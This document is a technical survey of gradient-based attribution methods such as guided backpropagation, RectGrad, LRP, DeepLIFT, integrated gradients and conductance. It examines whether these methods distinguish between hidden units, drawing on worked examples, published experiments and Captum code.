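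Springenberg and colleagues applied the method to hidden units in several convolutional layers and to units in the layer just before the output probabilities, and judged it by how sharp the pictures were. Leaving out inhibition is reasonable when the goal is to see what pattern a unit responds to, since a picture of what suppresses the unit is of little use for that. It is hard to defend when the goal is to rank the earlier units behind an activation, and they did not test such a ranking.

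The method is still in use. *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals* (2025) applies it to heart recordings to find the parts of a signal that support a class score. The paper gives much the same reason for using it, which is that it focuses on features with a positive influence.

### RectGrad

Kim, Koo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, proposed Rectified Gradient, or RectGrad, which contains both modified rules as special cases. It decides whether to pass the signal at a unit by multiplying the signal by the unit's activation $a$ and comparing the product with a threshold $\tau$:

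$$s' = \mathbb{1}[a\,s > \tau]\; s$$

A ReLU's activation is never negative, so with $\tau = 0$ the product exceeds the threshold only if the unit is on and the signal is positive, which is the guided rule. Adding a tiny positive constant to $a$ makes the condition depend only on the sign of the signal, which is the deconvnet rule. The equivalence also requires a last step in which RectGrad multiplies the signal at the network's input by the input values and sets negative results to zero.

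Kim and colleagues set $\tau$ separately for each layer, at a percentile of the products. Most of their comparisons used the 98th percentile, so only about 2% of the units in a layer passed the signal on. The pictures stayed about the same between the 20th and 80th percentiles, probably because most activations, and therefore most products, were zero.

Kim and colleagues justify multiplying activation by gradient with the function $f = a_1 + 10a_2 - 100a_3 + 1000a_4$ at the point $(3, 2, 1, 0)$. Choosing the largest activation would select $a_1$, which adds only 3, and choosing the largest gradient would select $a_4$, which adds nothing. The products are 3, 20, −100 and 0, so RectGrad selects $a_2$. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that $a_3$ dominates the value, but they discard it because a classifier picks the class with the largest score, and they consider the important units to be those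 that raise the score. This argument doesn't apply to a hidden unit, because the network doesn't choose the hidden unit with the largest value as its answer. If $f$ were a hidden unit's sum before its ReLU, $a_3$ would make the sum negative and so turn the unit off.

In all their tests, the methods explained class scores. In one, they deleted the CIFAR-10 pixels that each method ranked highest, retrained the network and measured its accuracy, so a lower area under the accuracy curve means a better ranking. The differences were small, with RectGrad scoring 0.5385, guided backpropagation 0.5504, the plain gradient 0.5568 and a random ranking 0.5562. RectGrad did much better at finding pixels that the network could do without. On the corresponding measure, where lower is again better, it scored 0.3382, compared with 0.4270 for guided backpropagation and 0.4438 for a random ranking.

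Kim and colleagues also found that, in a large image classifier, irrelevant regions often had fairly small gradients in the layers near the output, but this noise grew in layers closer to the image. A trace that stops a few layers below its target may therefore be cleaner than one that continues to the pixels, though they saw this pattern only for traces that began at the output.

### Running the methods in Captum

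Captum, a PyTorch library of attribution methods, has a class for applying each of the three methods to a hidden unit: `NeuronGradient`, `NeuronDeconvolution` and `NeuronGuidedBackprop`. Each class takes the model and the layer that contains the unit. The user then supplies an input and the unit's position. For example, `(4, 1, 2)` selects channel 4, row 1, column 2 of a convolutional layer. If the user gives a range of positions, Captum returns the attribution for the sum of those units. The user can also pass a function that computes the target from the layer's values, which makes it easy to negate the target.

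Captum implements guided backpropagation and the deconvnet by attaching hooks, small functions that intercept the backward signal, to the model's ReLUs. For guided backpropagation, it takes the gradient at the ReLU's input, which already includes the forward mask, and sets negative values to zero. For the deconvnet, it does the same to the gradient at the ReLU's output, which bypasses the forward mask.

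The hooks attach only to ReLUs defined as modules (`torch.nn.ReLU`). Many models call the function `torch.nn.functional.relu` instead, and the backward pass then applies the ordinary derivative. If a model contains no ReLU modules, all three classes return the plain gradient, and a user who doesn't know this could take the matching results as confirmation. The fix, given in Captum's *FAQ*, is to create the ReLUs as modules in the model's constructor. According to the same page, the modified methods do not support models compiled with PyTorch's JIT, and if a model reuses a layer module, attribution to a neuron in it generally covers only the last use. The modified methods make sense only for models that contain ReLUs, according to Captum's *Algorithm Comparison Matrix*.

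None of these classes directly scores the units of an intermediate layer. Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions* divides the methods into neuron attribution, which traces a hidden neuron back to the model's inputs, and layer attribution, which traces the model's output back to a hidden layer. Tracing one hidden layer back to another requires a workaround.

One option is to cut out the part of the network between the two layers and treat it as a model in its own right, with the earlier layer's activations as its input. The forum post *Gradient of activation array* contains code that does this for a class output. For a target in the third convolutional layer of a simple network without branches, and earlier units in the first, it could look like this:

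```python
segment = torch.nn.Sequential(net.conv2, net.relu2, net.conv3)
acts = net.relu1(net.conv1(image)).detach()
tracer = NeuronGuidedBackprop(segment, segment[2])
scores = tracer.attribute(acts, (4, 1, 2))
```

The result has one score for each unit in the first layer. The segment must include every connection between the two layers, including any skip connections. The scores are for the outputs of `relu1`, before any backward rule has acted at that ReLU, so a first-layer unit that was off can still get a nonzero score, as $h_2$ did with its gradient of 1.

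The other option is to wrap the model so that it outputs the target unit's activation, and then use a layer method. Captum has one that returns gradient times activation for each unit in a layer, a score covered in a later section. Captum lists no layer version of guided backpropagation or the deconvnet, so the cut-out segment is simpler for those two methods.

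## Does the result describe the chosen unit or only the input?

The signal that a deconvnet or guided backpropagation sends down depends on the starting unit and on the records left by the forward pass, which are the pooling switches and the on/off state of each ReLU. All the units in a layer share the same records. If the records mostly determine the signal, a trace from any of those units will give much the same scores, and the ranking will describe the network's response to the image rather than the chosen unit.

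### One layer back and two layers back

Suppose the small network had a second target unit, $v$, with the same weights as $u$ except that $h_3$ inhibits it less:

$$v = \text{ReLU}(2h_1 + h_2 - 0.1h_3) = \text{ReLU}(2 + 0 - 0.3) = 1.7$$

| Scores | Target $u$ (activation 0.5) | Target $v$ (activation 1.7) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $h_1, h_2, h_3$, all three methods | 2, 1, −0.5 | 2, 1, −0.1 |
| $a_1, a_2$, backpropagation | 1.5, −2.5 | 1.9, −2.1 |
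| $a_1, a_2$, deconvnet | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |
| $a_1, a_2$, guided backpropagation | 2, −2 | 2, −2 |

One layer back, the scores are again the target's own weights, so they are as specific to the target as they can be.

Two layers back, the deconvnet and guided backpropagation give the same scores for $u$ and $v$. These targets differ only in how strongly $h_3$ inhibits them, and both methods discard that signal. The gradient keeps it, so its scores differ between the two targets. For any target that $h_1$ excites and $h_3$ inhibits, guided backpropagation would score $a_1$ and $a_2$ in the ratio 1 to −1, whatever the sizes of the weights.

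Real layers have hundreds of units, so each step should preserve more of the difference between two targets. How much remains after many steps has to be measured.

### Swapping the unit and keeping the image

Mahendran and Vedaldi, in *Salient deconvolutional networks* (2016), built eight reversed networks from three yes/no choices. The choices are whether the backward pass uses the pooling switches or puts each value in the centre of its region, whether it applies the forward ReLU mask, and whether it sets negative signals to zero. The deconvnet, backpropagation and guided backpropagation (which they call DeSaliNet) are the three networks that use the switches and at least one of the two ReLU rules.

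They ran all eight on the most active hidden unit in a classifier's last pooling layer. Only the versions that removed negative signals recovered the edges of objects. The forward mask made the resulting pictures much sharper, while the pooling switches helped only slightly. Even without the switches, a network with both ReLU rules gave an arguably crisper picture than the deconvnet did.

They then tested whether the pictures depended on the chosen unit. They ran a photograph of a house through AlexNet (the network of Krizhevsky and colleagues) and stored the masks and switches. Keeping these fixed, they ran separate backward passes from the most active unit, from another unit chosen at random, and from a random positive mixture of all the units in the layer. They did this for the last pooling layer and for the layer of class scores, using the deconvnet, backpropagation and guided backpropagation.

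The pictures barely changed when a different unit was chosen, and they changed least for the class scores, the deeper of the two layers. Pictures from the two layers covered different amounts of the image, but that depends on the region each unit receives input from, which the architecture fixes. Pictures from a network with random weights covered the same extent.

Mahendran and Vedaldi conclude that the information recorded during the forward pass dominates the result and that reversed networks are poor at characterizing individual units. Their evidence is visual, though, and two pictures can look alike even when their pixels rank differently. They also looked only at pixels and did not compare scores for the units between the input and the chosen unit.

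The result also changes how to read the deconvnet pictures in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. Zeiler and Fergus selected the nine images that excited each feature map most, so the images already contained information about the unit before the backward pass. A pattern shared by all nine projections can therefore fairly describe the unit, even if each projection mostly reflects its own image. Someone explaining a single activation on a given image has no such set of projections to compare.

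The records themselves hold useful information. Mahendran and Vedaldi used the three methods to outline the main object in 4,276 photographs, starting from the highest class score. They measured intersection over union, which is the area inside both the predicted and true outlines divided by the area inside either. With AlexNet, backpropagation reached 57.1% and guided backpropagation 55.6%, compared with 46.3% for a fixed blob. The deconvnet reached only 48.3%, probably because it has no ReLU mask. But starting from a different class unit did not let them select which object to highlight.

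### Why the image comes back

In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) argue that the deconvnet and guided backpropagation partly reconstruct the input image, and would do so even in an untrained network.

Their main theorem concerns a network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a fully connected layer that outputs class scores. All the weights are independent random draws from a normal distribution with mean zero. If the convolutional layer has enough filters, guided backpropagation from any class score returns approximately the input image, up to a change of scale. (Leon Sixt found an error in the proof, which the latest version acknowledges.)

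The reason is easiest to see for one patch of the image, $y$. A filter $w$ is on for this patch if $w \cdot y > 0$, that is, if it points to the same side as the patch. Guided backpropagation adds up the filters that are on, weighting each by its connection to the class score if that connection is positive. The choice of class decides which filters get which weights, but random connections have nothing to do with the filters' directions. With enough filters, the sum therefore points the same way as the average contribution,

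$$\mathbb{E}\big[w\,\mathbb{1}[w \cdot y > 0]\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y \rVert}$$

where $c$ is the standard deviation of the weights. This is the patch itself, rescaled. Putting the patches back in their places gives the image.

The plain gradient keeps negative connections as well, and these cancel the positive ones on average, so the gradient looks like noise in a random network. The deconvnet also gives noise in this network because it includes the filters that are off, which cancel the ones that are on. With max-pooling added, the deconvnet starts to reproduce the image too. The largest value in a pooling region usually comes from a unit that is on, so the switches act roughly like the missing mask.

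Small filters matter because larger patches need more filters. For 3×3 colour patches, Nie and colleagues estimate that around a thousand filters at most would be needed to bring the error below 0.1. In their experiments, a random convolutional network with 64 filters reproduced the image better than a fully connected one with 70,000 hidden units, even though they had shrunk the image for the fully connected network.

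Trained weights are not random, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to them. Nie and colleagues therefore ran tests on VGG-16, a classifier with 16 layers of weights:

- For each of 10,000 ImageNet images, they picked two class scores at random and measured the distance between the two resulting pictures. The average distance was much larger for the gradient than for the other two methods.
- They altered a photograph of a panda very slightly, so that the network classified it as a busby, a type of hat. The gradient picture changed considerably, and the other two hardly at all.
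- They replaced the trained weights with random ones in the upper layers. Randomizing only the fully connected layers had almost no effect on the guided backpropagation picture.

The last test also shows that the result depends on more than the input. With a fully random VGG-16, the picture contained every detail of the photograph, but trained convolutional layers removed much of the background. The result describes the image as filtered by the lower layers, which are the same for every target above them.

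The first two tests conflict with Mahendran and Vedaldi, who saw little change even for backpropagation. Distances measured on 10,000 images are better evidence than a visual comparison of a few blurry pictures, so Nie and colleagues are probably right about the gradient. If so, the insensitivity comes from removing negative signals, not from tracing backwards in general.

All three tests started from class scores and ended at pixels. For hidden units, Nie and colleagues offer only one argument. They picked two units at random from VGG-16's first fully connected layer, found that their incoming weights had very similar histograms, and inferred that traces from any two units in that layer would be almost the same. This inference is weak because two units can have the same weights in a different order, which gives them identical histograms even though they can respond to very different inputs.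 Supporting it would require either the randomness assumption again or a direct comparison of the traces.

In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) extend the theory to RectGrad and to some forms of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of rules that divide a unit's value among the units feeding it. They also drop the assumption that the weights are normally distributed and assume only that they point in all directions equally often.

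They measured how closely the scores matched the image using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. Starting from the gradient in VGG-16, they switched one layer at a time to a modified rule, from the top down. The more layers they switched, the more closely the result matched the image. This held for both random and trained weights, though the match was worse in the trained network. These experiments also traced activations back to pixels rather than to earlier units, but they support the idea that the problem builds up with depth.

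### Why the starting point fades

*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) gives a different mathematical reason for the same insensitivity. It applies most directly to the LRP rule that passes a signal down only in proportion to positive contributions. Each step of this rule multiplies the signal by a matrix with no negative entries, so tracing through many layers multiplies it by a product of such matrices.

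Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions on the columns, these products approach a rank-one matrix. A rank-one matrix sends every vector to a multiple of the same vector. Once the product is close to rank one, the starting signal can change the scale or sign of the scores but has little effect on their proportions.

This can happen quickly. Suppose that two targets, $p$ and $q$, sit in a layer of two units and that every layer below has the same backward matrix:

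$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

A trace from $p$ starts with the signal (1, 0) and a trace from $q$ with (0, 1).

| Layers back | Scores from $p$ | Scores from $q$ | Cosine similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3, 1 | 1, 2 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 10, 5 | 5, 5 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 35, 20 | 20, 15 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 125, 75 | 75, 50 | 0.999 |

One layer back, the units rank in opposite orders in the traces from $p$ and $q$. Two layers back, there is a tie in the trace from $q$, and from the third layer on, the same unit ranks first in both traces. By the fourth, that unit has 62.5% of the total score in the trace from $p$ and 60% in the trace from $q$.

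The columns of a non-negative matrix span a cone. Each further multiplication produces columns inside the previous cone, and the cone narrows until it is almost a single line. Negative entries can prevent this. For example, if the top-right entry of $A$ were −1, the scores four layers back would be (39, 55) and (−55, −16). But a few negative entries may not be enough. In simulations by Sixt and colleagues, matrices with weak negative parts still converged.

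Sixt and colleagues measured the effect in real networks by replacing the signal at the top with two random vectors, propagating both down, and computing the cosine similarity between them at every layer. They call this measure cosine similarity convergence. They tested VGG-16, ResNet-50 (a deeper classifier in which connections skip over layers) and a small six-layer network, using five random vectors for each of 200 images.

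The similarity rose to at least 0.99 for nearly all the modified methods, including the deconvnet, guided backpropagation and RectGrad. One LRP variant with a strong negative part converged less on VGG-16 but gave noisier pictures. The LRP rule that uses only positive contributions was among the fastest to converge, and even in the six-layer network its median similarity differed from 1 by less than a millionth.

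The theorem about matrix products doesn't cover the deconvnet or guided backpropagation, because rectifying the signal makes their backward pass nonlinear. The measurement is therefore the only evidence for these two methods. Sixt and colleagues describe their failure as a different one, in line with the analysis by Nie and colleagues.

DeepLIFT, which compares each activation with its value on a reference input, was the only one of the modified methods that did not converge. It keeps separate positive and negative scores but lets each feed into the other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, DeepLIFT converged too. The plain gradient and gradient times input do not converge.

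The converging methods also produced nearly the same picture for a random class as for the correct one. Sixt and colleagues compared the two pictures using a similarity index that is 1 for identical images. The converging methods scored very close to 1 and the others between 0.4 and 0.8. They suggest that people overlooked the similarity because most test images contain one object, so nobody expected the picture to change with the class.

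### Randomizing the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) proposed a related test that keeps the target fixed and changes the network. They replace the trained weights with random ones, one layer at a time from the top down, and check whether the picture changes. According to Sixt and colleagues, Adebayo and colleagues reported a failure only for guided backpropagation. When Sixt and colleagues repeated the test on more methods, the deconvnet, RectGrad and several forms of LRP failed too. They also confirmed a bug in the original code that had made guided backpropagation look insensitive to the early layers, but its failure for the upper layers remained.

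All these tests trace a class score to pixels, so their lesson applies to a hidden unit only by analogy. If randomizing the weights in the layers just below a target leaves its attribution scores unchanged, those scores can't depend much on what the layers learned.

Binder and colleagues (2023) object to the randomization test itself. According to Zheng and colleagues' summary, Binder's group found that methods that do badly under randomization often do well when tested by removing the highest-scoring pixels and measuring how much the output falls. They suggest that randomizing from the top probably preserves the scale of the activations. Large activations then still make large contributions, so a method that follows them can legitimately give a similar picture after randomization.

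Zheng and colleagues tested this explanation on a trained VGG-16. In each layer, they selected either the largest 10% of activations or the smallest 10% of the non-zero ones, and propagated the signal from each set back to the pixels. If large activations were responsible, the two sets should have given different results. For low layers, the results differed in how closely they matched the image, but this difference disappeared for high layers.

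This is close to the unit-swapping test because it compares different groups of hidden units in the same layer. It counts against Binder and colleagues' explanation, but it also suggests that the choice of units has little effect in high layers. However, Zheng and colleagues measured similarity to the image, and two sets of scores can be equally similar to an image without being similar to each other.

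Zheng and colleagues also dispute the idea that these methods ignore the upper layers entirely. When they deleted most of the weights there instead of randomizing them, the pictures lost much of their content. But they kept only 0.25% of the input units in the fully connected layers. A method whose pictures change after such a large deletion may still fail to distinguish two units in an intact network.

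They conclude that modified backpropagation shows which input information the network used and does not score the inputs by importance. This is a reasonable defence of the pictures, but it does not help someone who wants to rank the inputs.

Guided backpropagation in particular still draws this criticism. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists failing sanity checks as the characteristic problem of methods that modify the backward rules, with guided backpropagation as its example.

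### A benchmark with known answers

Randomization shows what a method is insensitive to, but not whether its scores are right. To test whether they are, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, asked a network questions about computer-generated images of three to ten simple shapes on a plain background. In the simpler part of the benchmark, each of the 39,761 questions is about a single object (for example, what material the only tiny cyan sphere is made of), so the scores should fall on that object. Arras and colleagues traced the output unit for the network's predicted answer back to the pixels and measured the share of the total score that fell on the right object.

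| Method | Mean share on the right object |
| --- | --- |
| LRP, positive contributions only in the hidden layers | 0.85 |
| Excitation backpropagation (the same rule in every layer) | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients (averages gradients between a baseline and the input) | 0.71 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 |

These figures cover questions that the network answered correctly. The deconvnet was one of the two worst of the ten methods by a wide margin. Its accuracy was near zero when Arras and colleagues applied its rule to every ReLU, and about 0.15 higher when they applied it only to the convolutional layers. They chose the best variant of each method on the benchmark itself, so all the figures are optimistic. Samek also co-invented LRP, the winning method.

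The ranking is surprising because the two best methods use the rule that Sixt and colleagues found to be almost independent of its starting point. Both results can be correct, because the experiments changed different things. Sixt and colleagues kept the forward pass fixed and changed only the starting signal. Arras and colleagues kept the image and changed the question, which is also an input to the network and therefore alters the hidden activations. A trace that depends on those activations can highlight the right object even if the starting unit contributes almost nothing.

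A method can therefore score well on CLEVR-XAI even if it would give two hidden units the same explanation on the same input. The deconvnet's poor score is harder to excuse because it used information from the forward pass.

Arras and colleagues also question whether pictures for different classes should differ at all. An image classifier processes the image in the same way for every class until the last layer, so the important features may be largely the same. This is a fair reason not to expect completely different pictures, but the classes weight those features differently, and the gradient reflects this difference while guided backpropagation mostly doesn't.

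### Rankings of intermediate units

Most of these experiments compare pixels. The cosine measurements by Sixt and colleagues come closest to testing how a hidden unit is traced back to earlier units, because they follow the signal through the intermediate layers, but they start from random signals at the top of the network instead of a single hidden unit. None of the experiments traces back from two hidden units and compares the resulting rankings of units a few layers below.

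For convolutional layers, Sixt and colleagues computed the similarity separately at each position of a feature map, and they note that small filters slow convergence across positions. Scores for two targets at different positions may therefore fall in different parts of an earlier layer, simply because the targets receive input from different regions. At any one position, the order of the channels could still be nearly the same for both targets. A ranking can then seem specific to its target because it changes with the target's position, even though it contains little information about the target's channel.

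A second trace on the same input can help show whether a ranking of earlier units is specific to the target unit. This trace starts from a unit in the same layer and at the same position as the target, but in a different channel. If the two rankings are almost identical, the scores probably reflect the input and the shared lower layers. Repeating the comparison with several units is useful because two channels can respond to similar patterns and therefore have similar causes.

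Subtracting the second trace from the first may not isolate what is specific to the target. Contrastive versions of LRP do a similar subtraction with class scores, and Sixt and colleagues found that it leaves the underlying convergence in place. In the two-unit example, four layers back, subtracting the normalized scores for $q$ from those for $p$ leaves 2.5 percentage points for one unit and −2.5 for the other. In a real network, a remainder that small could easily be noise.

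## How can a unit's activation be divided among earlier units?

Of the methods covered so far, the plain gradient best preserves the differences between target units. But it measures how sensitive the target unit's activation is to each earlier unit, rather than how much each one contributed. Several methods therefore divide the activation itself among the earlier units, in shares that add up to a known total.

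### Gradient times activation

The simplest of these methods multiplies each earlier unit's activation by its gradient:

$$R_i = a_i\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial a_i}$$

In the small network, the scores of 3 for $a_1$ and −2.5 for $a_2$ add up exactly to $u = 0.5$ because once the input determines which ReLUs are on, the rest of the calculation is just multiplying by weights and adding. Near this input, $u = 1.5a_1 - 2.5a_2$, with no constant term.

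A bias adds a constant that the scores leave out, because the bias is not an earlier unit. If the sum that feeds $u$ had a bias of 1, $u$ would be 1.5, but the two scores would still add up to 0.5. With curved nonlinearities such as the sigmoid, the scores also generally don't add up to the unit's activation, because the tangent at one point doesn't generally pass through the origin.

*How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) describes two ways in which the product of a unit's activation and its gradient can mislead. The first is saturation. Suppose $y = 2x$ and the output is $\min(y, 1)$. (The paper prints max, but the example only works with min.) At $x = 1$, small changes in $y$ leave the output at 1, so the gradient is zero and $y$ gets no credit, even though the output came entirely from it. The second is overshoot. If the output is $\max(y - 1, 0)$ and $y$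 is 1.1, the output is 0.1, but $y$ scores 1.1.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP starts with the target's activation, which it calls relevance, and hands it down one layer at a time. Let $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$ be the contribution of unit $i$ to the sum of unit $j$ in the next layer, and let $z_j$ be that whole sum, including any bias. The epsilon rule gives each earlier unit relevance in proportion to its contribution:

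$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j$$

The small number $\varepsilon$ prevents division by values close to zero. If we ignore it, the 0.5 at $u$ splits into 2 for $h_1$, 0 for $h_2$ and −1.5 for $h_3$. The 2 at $h_1$ then splits into 4 for $a_1$ and −2 for $a_2$, since they contributed 2 and −1 to a sum of 1. The −1.5 at $h_3$ splits into −1 for $a_1$ and −0.5 for $a_2$. The totals are 3 for $a_1$ and −2.5 for $a_2$, as before.

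Ancona and colleagues explain this agreement by proving that the epsilon rule (often written ε-LRP) is equivalent to backpropagation with a modified gradient, multiplied by the activation at the end. The modified gradient replaces the slope of each nonlinearity $f$ with the ratio $f(z)/z$. For a ReLU that ratio is 1 or 0, the same as the slope, so in a ReLU network ε-LRP and gradient times activation are the same method. For a sigmoid, $f(0)$ is 0.5, so the ratio becomes very large near zero. Ancona and colleagues found that ε-LRP failed to produce meaningful attributions with sigmoid units.

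Another LRP rule, the positive-weight rule, shares relevance only among positive contributions:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{\max(z_{ij}, 0)}{\sum_k \max(z_{kj}, 0)}\,R_j$$

Here the whole 0.5 goes to $h_1$ and then to $a_1$, while $a_2$ gets nothing. The scores again add up to the right total, but the rule leaves out the inhibition from $h_3$ and $a_2$. Over many layers, its scores also barely depend on the target.

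### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT divides a difference instead of a value. It runs the network on the actual input and on a baseline, records every unit's activation in both runs, and explains why the target's activation changed. With bars marking baseline values, the process starts from $u - \bar{u}$ and uses the Rescale rule:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij} - \bar{z}_{ij}}{z_j - \bar{z}_j}\,R_j$$

Ancona and colleagues show that this rule is also backpropagation with a modified gradient. It replaces the slope of each nonlinearity with $(f(z) - f(\bar{z}))/(z - \bar{z})$, the slope of the straight line between the two points on its curve, and multiplies the final result by $a_i - \bar{a}_i$. The rule gives the same scores as ε-LRP if the baseline is zero, there are no biases, and the nonlinearities pass through the origin.

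With a different baseline, DeepLIFT accounts for the path through $h_2$ that the gradient missed. Suppose the baseline is $a_1 = 0$ and $a_2 = 1$, which is the network with $a_1$ removed. Between the baseline and the actual input, $h_1$ goes from 0 to 1, $h_2$ from 1 to 0 and $h_3$ from 1 to 3. Their scores are 2, −1 and −1, and $a_1$ scores zero, which matches the effect of removing it. $h_2$ now has a score even though it is off, because switching it off lowered $u$.

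Ancona and colleagues show that when a network multiplies activations together, the Rescale rule's scores no longer add up to the difference between the unit's activation and its reference activation. They also show that the rule gave meaningless results on recurrent networks with multiplicative gates.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, averages the gradient over a straight line from the baseline to the actual values. For a target $u$ and the activations $a$ of an earlier layer,

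$$R_i = (a_i - \bar{a}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial u}{\partial a_i}\bigg|_{\bar{a} + t(a - \bar{a})}dt$$

The scores always add up to $u - \bar{u}$, a property known as completeness. They also handle the saturation example, where the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by $y = 2$ gives $y$ a score of 1, which is the full output.

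Integrated gradients needs one backward pass for each point on the line. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) gives 20 to 300 as the recommended number of points. DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass and is often a good substitute. Ancona and colleagues found that the two methods' scores for network outputs correlated very highly, except in a recurrent network with multiplicative gates.

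### The baseline problem

Differences need a starting point, and the small network shows how much depends on it.

| Baseline $(a_1, a_2)$ | $u$ at the baseline | Total to divide | Integrated gradients | DeepLIFT (Rescale) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 3, −2.5 | 3, −2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0 |
| (1, 2) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.19, 0.31 | 0, 0.5 |

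In the last row, $a_2$ gets a positive score, although it inhibits $u$. It fell from 2 in the baseline to 1, so it inhibits $u$ less than it did. The score correctly explains why $u$ is higher than it was at (1, 2), but it can't be used to tell whether $a_2$ excites $u$.

Another problem, shown in the middle rows, is that an earlier unit scores zero if its value is the same in the baseline and the actual input, however much the target depends on it. Lundstrom and colleagues describe this problem for pixels. With a black image as the baseline, every black pixel scores zero, even the black pixels of a blackbird that the network is recognizing.

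Researchers have tried blurred images, random noise or a sample of training images as baselines, and have also averaged the scores from a black and a white image. When scores are averaged over several baselines, they add up to the target's activation minus its average activation on those baselines. Training images are probably the most sensible choice for a hidden unit, because they let us ask why the unit is more active on this image than on a typical one, using activations that the network actually produces.

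### Scores for the units in between

Most work on these methods has assigned scores to a network's inputs. In 2018, two groups proposed scores for hidden units, but both used them mainly to explain the network's output, written $F$ here.

Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, average the gradient of $F$ with respect to a hidden unit $y$ over a chosen distribution of inputs $P$:

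$$\text{Influence}_y = \int \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\bigg|_{x} P(x)\,dx$$

With a single input, this internal influence is just the gradient. Averaging the gradient over all images of a class gives a score for the whole class. Averaging it along a line from a baseline $x'$ gives a score close to integrated gradients, but without multiplying by the change in $y$.

Dhamdhere and colleagues include that change. Their measure, conductance, is the part of the integrated gradients attribution that flows through $y$:

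$$\text{Cond}_y = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

The conductances of all the units in a layer add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. Computing them this way is slow, because it requires the gradient of every hidden unit with respect to every input. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, found a shortcut. By the chain rule, the sum over inputs of $(x_i - x'_i)\,\partial y/\partial x_i$ is just the rate at which $y$ changes along the line. Conductance is therefore

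$$\text{Cond}_y = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\,\frac{dy}{dt}\,dt \approx \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\bigg|_{x^{(k)}}\left(y^{(k)} - y^{(k-1)}\right)$$

where $x^{(k)}$ is the $k$th of $n$ points on the line and $y^{(k)}$ is the unit's activation there. One backward pass per point now scores every unit in a layer.

In the small network, with $u$ in place of $F$ and (0, 1) as the baseline, the middle units come out as follows.

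| Score | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internal influence along the line | 0.67 | 0.33 | −0.17 | 0.83 |
| Conductance | 0.67 | −0.33 | −0.33 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients on the middle layer | 2 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Internal influence gives $h_2$ a positive score because increasing $h_2$ would raise $u$, while conductance gives it a negative score because $h_2$ fell. The last two rows differ because the methods follow different paths between the same endpoints. Conductance moves $a_1$ from 0 to 2, and $u$ is off for two thirds of the way. Integrated gradients moves the middle units directly in a straight line, through combinations of values that no setting of $a_1$ and $a_2$ produces, and $u$ stays on throughout.

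### Tests on network outputs

Dhamdhere and colleagues compared conductance with three other scores on two convolutional networks, one that classifies images and one that judges the sentiment of reviews. They scored whole filters, grouping all the units in a channel together. In one test, they removed filters one at a time and correlated each score with the drop in the output, using 100 inputs per network. In another, they scored the image classifier's filters on training images, then trained a simple classifier on the highest-scoring filters to tell five classes apart.

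| Score | Correlation with removal, images | Correlation with removal, sentiment | Accuracy with 5 filters | Accuracy with 20 filters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 | 68.9% | 87.8% |
| Gradient times activation | 0.92 | 0.99 | 56.9% | 84.4% |
| Internal influence | 0.49 | −0.43 | 48.5% | 72.5% |
| Activation alone | 0.07 | 0.19 | 46.5% | 60.5% |

The accuracies combine four sets of five classes, with about 20 test images per class. Conductance's lead over gradient times activation is large with 5 filters, but with 20 filters it is small enough that part of it could be due to chance.

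Dhamdhere and colleagues dismiss the high correlations for gradient times activation as an artefact, because removing one filter at a time is much like taking a gradient. Their point about the test is fair, but someone who wants to predict the effect of removing single units would be right to prefer gradient times activation, which takes less compute. Conductance did well when several filters were removed together. On average, removing 3.7 of the highest-conductance filters changed the image classifier's answer, and only 3 of the 100 images required removing more than 10. Removing the 10 filters with the highest internal influence changed the answer for only 5 images.

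This comparison is slightly unfair to internal influence because it used only the version averaged along a line, while Leino and colleagues mostly averaged over images of a class. They ranked the 4,096 units in a layer of VGG-16 by their influence on a class score, kept the most influential and set the rest to zero. For chainsaws, the share of images that the network recognized rose from 14% to 71%, but to only 21% when they ranked units by activation. Precision stayed at 1.0 in all five classes they tried. However, they chose the number of units that gave the best recall, which inflates the results for both rankings.

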